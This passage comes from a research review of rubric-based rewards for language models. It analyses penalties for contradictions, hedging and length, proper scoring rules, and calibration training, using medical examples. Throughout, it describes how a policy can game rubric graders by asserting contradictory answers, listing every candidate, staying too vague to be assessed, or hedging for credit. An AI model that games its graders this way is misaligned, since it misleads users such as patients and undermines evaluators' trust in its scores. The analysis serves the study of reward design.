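| Cancel the 5 points for the dose | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Zero for the whole response | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

Only the zero score puts D below A, which seems right for an answer that could lead to a dangerous dose. But false alarms would also give C a zero 13% of the time, which would add a lot of noise to the comparisons within a group.

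With cancellation, a false alarm affects only the criterion concerned, and nobody has to choose the size of a penalty. In the two-cause example, an answer that commits to the likelier cause now earns an average of 5 × 0.60 × 0.87 = 2.6 points, while one that asserts both earns 5 × 0.31 = 1.6. With four equally likely causes, however, committing to one earns only 1.1 points on average, so asserting all four still earns more unless the grader detects contradictions more reliably.

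Cancellation works much like Cambridge's NOT label but doesn't need a list of expected errors. The grader does have to identify which claims conflict, whereas for a deduction or a zero it only has to decide whether the answer contradicts itself. Cancellation seems the best default. A zero is better reserved for a few decisions, such as a dose, where following the wrong part of the answer could cause harm and someone has measured how often the grader flags contradictions that aren't there.

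### A training run with a penalty for contradictions

None of the training runs described so far isolates the effect of a consistency check. PatternRL, from *Beyond Correctness*, comes closest. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 0.02 if a second model finds a contradiction. It also deducts 0.02 for empty displays of reasoning and 0.05 each for repetition and leaked reasoning, up to a total of 0.1. To save computation, the second model checks only 60% of responses.

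The table gives the share of responses with a contradiction for two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.96% | 9.65% |
| Reward for correctness only | 13.83% | 9.91% |
| Correctness and the four penalties | 11.01% | 10.85% |

The smaller model produced fewer contradictions when trained with the penalties than when rewarded for correctness alone, while the larger model produced slightly more. Training used all four penalties together, and the results come from single runs, so neither change can be attributed to the deduction for contradictions. That deduction was also small, and it never affected wrong answers because their reward was already at its minimum of zero.

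The labelling rules may explain some of the increase in the larger model. A contradiction inside leaked reasoning counts only as leakage, and the penalties cut leakage from 31.5% of responses to 17.2%. With less leaked reasoning, the grader may have counted contradictions that it would previously have labelled as leakage. A clearer test would train the same model twice, changing only whether contradictions are penalised, and count every contradiction in the final answers wherever it occurs.

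## When is a long or hedged answer the right one?

Length penalties and contradiction checks can both penalise good answers, because some questions need a long answer and others cannot be answered honestly without expressing doubt.

### Readers who want breadth

Someone who asks for a literature survey wants to know what researchers have tried and where they disagree. An answer that gives only the most likely view fails this reader, even if it is accurate. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set for such questions, and several of the experiments described earlier use it to measure coverage. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, generated about 21,400 questions from sections of survey articles in 75 research fields. Each question has a rubric of up to eight items, which may require a particular finding, an explanation, a comparison or a citation.

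Yifei and colleagues then asked 31 annotators, nearly all of them doctoral students, whether these items belonged in an answer. The annotators judged that 87% of the items deserved at least a sentence, and that leaving an item out would make the answer worse in 69% to 74% of cases, depending on how the rubric was produced. The best of the 18 systems tested reached 75% coverage and fully addressed fewer than half of the items on limitations and comparisons. On these questions, systems omit content that readers want, and a reward for coverage pushes them to include it.

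A broad answer doesn't have to be enormously long, however. Rubrics average 7.5 items, so an answer with one sentence per item would have about eight sentences, though some items deserve more. The test set also provides little evidence about contested questions, because its makers removed questions on which experts' answers would probably vary a lot.

ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, has longer rubrics, with 14.3 criteria per question and weights from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used it in *Autorubric* to test their rubric-grading software. Their two graders disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about enumeration or depth. So even when breadth is the goal, a grader may reward a list of topics more reliably than a judgement about them.

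The case for coverage in medicine is that missing an unlikely condition could be fatal. A differential diagnosis, a doctor's list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, therefore includes some unlikely ones. Suppose a sentence about a warning sign takes five seconds to read and matters to one reader in 1,000. A thousand readers would spend 83 minutes on it in total, which is well worth it if one of them gets to hospital in time as a result. The argument holds for only a few such sentences, because a hundred would take each reader more than eight minutes, and some would give up before reaching the one that applied to them.

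Missing information can also justify a longer answer. For the baby with a fever, the HealthBench physicians accept either asking for the missing facts or giving separate advice for each likely case. The separate advice is longer and full of conditions, but the parent learns what to do in each case.

Models seem to rarely state their assumptions or mention missing context when they answer an unclear question. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models express doubt, included some questions that left out what they were referring to. The models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

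### What an honest hedge tells the reader

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a patient's symptoms have cause A with 60% probability and cause B with 40%. One response is "A, about 60%; B if the blood test is positive". Another is "it may be A, and it is B". Both mention A and B, so a grader that checks only whether the true cause is mentioned gives both full credit.

The first response ranks the causes, giving A 60% and B 40%, and names the test that would help decide between them. If the evidence for A were stronger, a well-calibrated model would raise the 60%. The second response gives the reader no usable estimate, because A and B can't both be the cause.

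A scoring rule can measure the difference. It scores stated probabilities once the truth is known, and it is "proper" if stating the probabilities one actually believes gives the best score on average. One proper rule, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. The table treats "may be" and "could be either" as 50%.

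| Answer | Stated confidence in A and B | Brier score if A is true | Brier score if B is true | Average Brier score | Average points out of 5 if any mention counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A, about 60%; otherwise B" | 60%, 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 5 |
| "It could be either" | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 |
| "It is A" | 100%, 0% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 3 |
| "It may be A, and it is B" | 50%, 100% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 5 |
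| "It is A"; later, "It is B" | 100%, 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |

The honest 60/40 answer has the best average score. Asserting both causes always incurs a penalty of 1 because one of the two claims is always false, yet the lenient grader gives it full points. A vague "either" scores only 0.02 worse than the honest answer, so the rule does little to discourage it, but the gap would widen to 0.32 if A were 90% likely.

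Naming the test helps a doctor more than giving the exact percentage. Suppose the test is positive in 90% of patients with B and 10% of patients with A. A positive result raises the probability of B to 86%, and a negative one raises the probability of A to 93%. A doctor who updates on the result would have an average Brier score of 0.18 instead of 0.48.

A grader using a rubric can check whether a response ranks its alternatives and whether its percentages add up, but can't tell from one response whether 60% was the right figure. That requires collecting many claims made at 60% confidence and counting how many were true.

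### Training models to state their confidence

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied a proper scoring rule to whole paragraphs. They call a model calibrated if people who read its text then make well-calibrated forecasts when answering related questions.

They began by sampling many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. A second model merged these into one paragraph with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples named one band as the answer and 5% another, for example, the summary would say so. Llama learned to imitate such summaries and then went through reinforcement learning. In that stage, a simulated reader saw the paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a question about its topic. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the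 earlier model, the reward was

$$\log p_y - \lambda\,\left|\,1 - \sum_{y'} p_{y'}\,\right|$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer, and the sum covers all the answers it finds in the paragraph.

The second term closes a loophole similar to the contradiction problem in rubrics. The simulated reader judges each answer separately, so its probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If a paragraph led it to give both A and B 100%, the first term would reach its maximum, log 1 = 0, whichever answer was right. Multiplying all the probabilities by a factor $s$ above 1 adds $\log s$ to the first term, but the second term subtracts $\lambda(s-1)$. Since $\log s$ is always smaller than $s-1$, inflating the probabilities never raises the reward if $\lambda$ is above 1. The honest 60/40 paragraph then averages −0.67, while asserting both answers earns less than −1.

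The trained model gave readers better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained only for factual accuracy, with equal or better accuracy. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and medical questions. It also carried over to writing biographies, a task the training didn't include.

Band and colleagues noticed that their models' biographies made more claims that were correct but less precise, a side effect that raised measured accuracy. A scoring rule for confidence can therefore encourage some vagueness. The rule also doesn't penalize length, so a paragraph could contain any amount of irrelevant material as long as the reader still forecast well.

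Later papers differ in whether the model gives one confidence for the whole answer or one for each claim. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) fixes the answer first, then uses GRPO to train the model to state its uncertainty as a single number. The reward depends on how closely this number matches a calibrated estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong. The model can't raise its reward by padding the answer, because the answer is already fixed. But a single number can't show that an answer's advice on when to call a doctor is more certain than its explanation of a fever. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) makes this objection and trains a model to give a separate confidence for each claim in a long answer. This seems to suit rubric-graded answers better, because they contain many claims of uneven reliability.

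### Pressure to guess and pressure to list

Critics usually complain that the way language models are graded makes them too confident. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In one of their examples, a model was asked for a person's birthday, but only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

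"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10 against a rubric. Even there, the instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" answer containing invented facts.

As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. As with the threshold suggested earlier for rubric rewards, answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. (For 75%, the paper prints a deduction of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Because the threshold is in the question, evaluators can vary it and check whether the model declines more often as it rises.

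This pressure to guess and the pressure to hedge under rubrics come from the same gap in the scoring. Under a presence-based criterion, a response also earns nothing for "I don't know" and often loses nothing for a wrong statement. The two kinds of scoring differ in how many answers a response may contain. For the 60/40 patient, asserting A scores best on a test that accepts one answer, while mentioning both causes scores best under a lenient rubric criterion. A model trained on both kinds of task would guess when only one answer counts, list candidates when there is room for several, and rarely say that it doesn't know.

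Human preferences may also make a model sound more confident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare answers often prefer confident and fluent ones, and reward models trained on their choices learn to score such answers higher. A policy that learned from all three sources might list many possibilities and sound sure of each.

### Graders that count every caveat as hedging

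A developer who wants less hedging must first define hedging for the grader. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of how easily graders' verdicts change, uses a definition from an earlier benchmark of political questions. That definition includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats about the position. One version of the grader's instructions asks for a rating from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (no discernible position), and the other asks only whether the response is hedged.

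Neither version of the definition takes into account whether the caveat is true or warranted by the evidence. "A, about 60%; B if the blood test is positive" contains a statement of uncertainty and an alternative, so a grader would probably label it as hedged. One of the study's question templates is "Evaluate the evidence for and against" a political position. Any response that follows this instruction must include opposing arguments, but the grader checking for hedges must ignore the question. The study describes hedging as reasonable on these questions. The definition works for measuring whether graders stick to a verdict, but it would make a poor penalty in training.

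A developer might also overestimate how firm such verdicts are. The nine graders changed 0.1% of their verdicts when they were simply asked the yes-or-no question about hedging again, but 54.0% when a challenger claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. Graders in training don't normally face objections, but the result shows that repeating a verdict consistently is weak evidence that the verdict is well founded.

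Penalising every hedge would train the policy to be overconfident. Suppose the reward deducts $d$ points for hedging in the two-cause example. Mentioning both causes would earn $5-d$ and asserting A would earn 3 on average, so the policy scores higher by asserting A when $d$ exceeds 2. It would then be wrong 40% of the time without warning the reader. A deduction for contradictions also had to exceed 2 points to work, even with perfect detection. If the grader can't distinguish contradictions from honest hedges, any penalty large enough to stop contradictions also stops honest hedging.

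Length penalties are milder in this respect. At OpenAI's rate for HealthBench, the words "about 60%" lower a score by 0.05 points out of 100, far less than a standard paragraph of caution does.

Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a grader answer "cannot assess" when a response doesn't give enough information to judge a criterion. By default in their experiments, the software then leaves that criterion out of the score. This is sensible for evaluation, but it could favour vagueness if the score is used as a training reward. A response that satisfies three of five equally weighted criteria and fails the other two scores 0.60. If it is too vague for the grader to assess one of those two, it scores 3/4, or 0.75. Counting such criteria as unsatisfied, which the software also allows, removes the advantage.

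### How to test whether the extra text is useful

One way to detect reward-driven hedging is to compare how often a model hedges its right and wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was therefore a weak sign of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, a reader could use the wording to pick out the wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

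Taking the same measurement before and after rubric training would help show whether a policy hedges for credit, since such a policy should also hedge more when it is right. If the two figures rose to 60% and 55%, the policy would be hedging far more than before, but readers would learn less from its hedges.

Researchers can test whether a passage is useful by deleting it and seeing whether readers decide differently. Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from answers but measured the effect on coverage. Band and colleagues' method offers a better measure, since one group of readers could make forecasts from the full answer and another from the shortened one. The test cases would have to include rare emergencies, because otherwise a warning that matters to one patient in 1,000 would look useless.

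A third experiment would change the rubric while keeping the user's need the same. Researchers could train two policies on the same medical questions, with all the criteria for safety disclaimers removed from one policy's rubrics. If the policy trained without those criteria wrote far fewer disclaimers, the reward must have caused the difference, since the patients' situations were identical. *Rubric Dropout* comes close to this design, but it removes criteria at random, so every kind of criterion still counts some of the time. The proposed experiment would identify the cause of the disclaimers, but someone would still have to judge whether patients needed them.

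The position of the decisive advice is easier to measure. In the answer discussed earlier, the instruction to call 911 came after 2,165 characters, so a reader would need almost a minute and a half to reach it. Researchers could record this distance for each answer throughout training. A long survey that opens with its conclusion would do well on this test, as would a differential diagnosis that begins with what to do now.

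Grader models are a poor substitute for readers in judging length. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of 100 synthetic chatbot responses. It identified 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too verbose.

Experts are a better choice, though they don't always agree either. When Yifei and colleagues' annotators compared two answers to a research question, they agreed with each other 84% of the time. A grader that directly compared the answers agreed with the annotators 71% of the time, and adding rubric coverage to its judgement raised its agreement to 74%. So coverage helped the grader predict which answer experts preferred, but only a little.

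Asking people which answer they prefer also has a weakness, because they may choose the more confident one. It would be better to ask what they would do after reading each answer and compare that with what the case required. For the patient with a 60% chance of A, the better answer is the one that leads more doctors to order the blood test before starting treatment.
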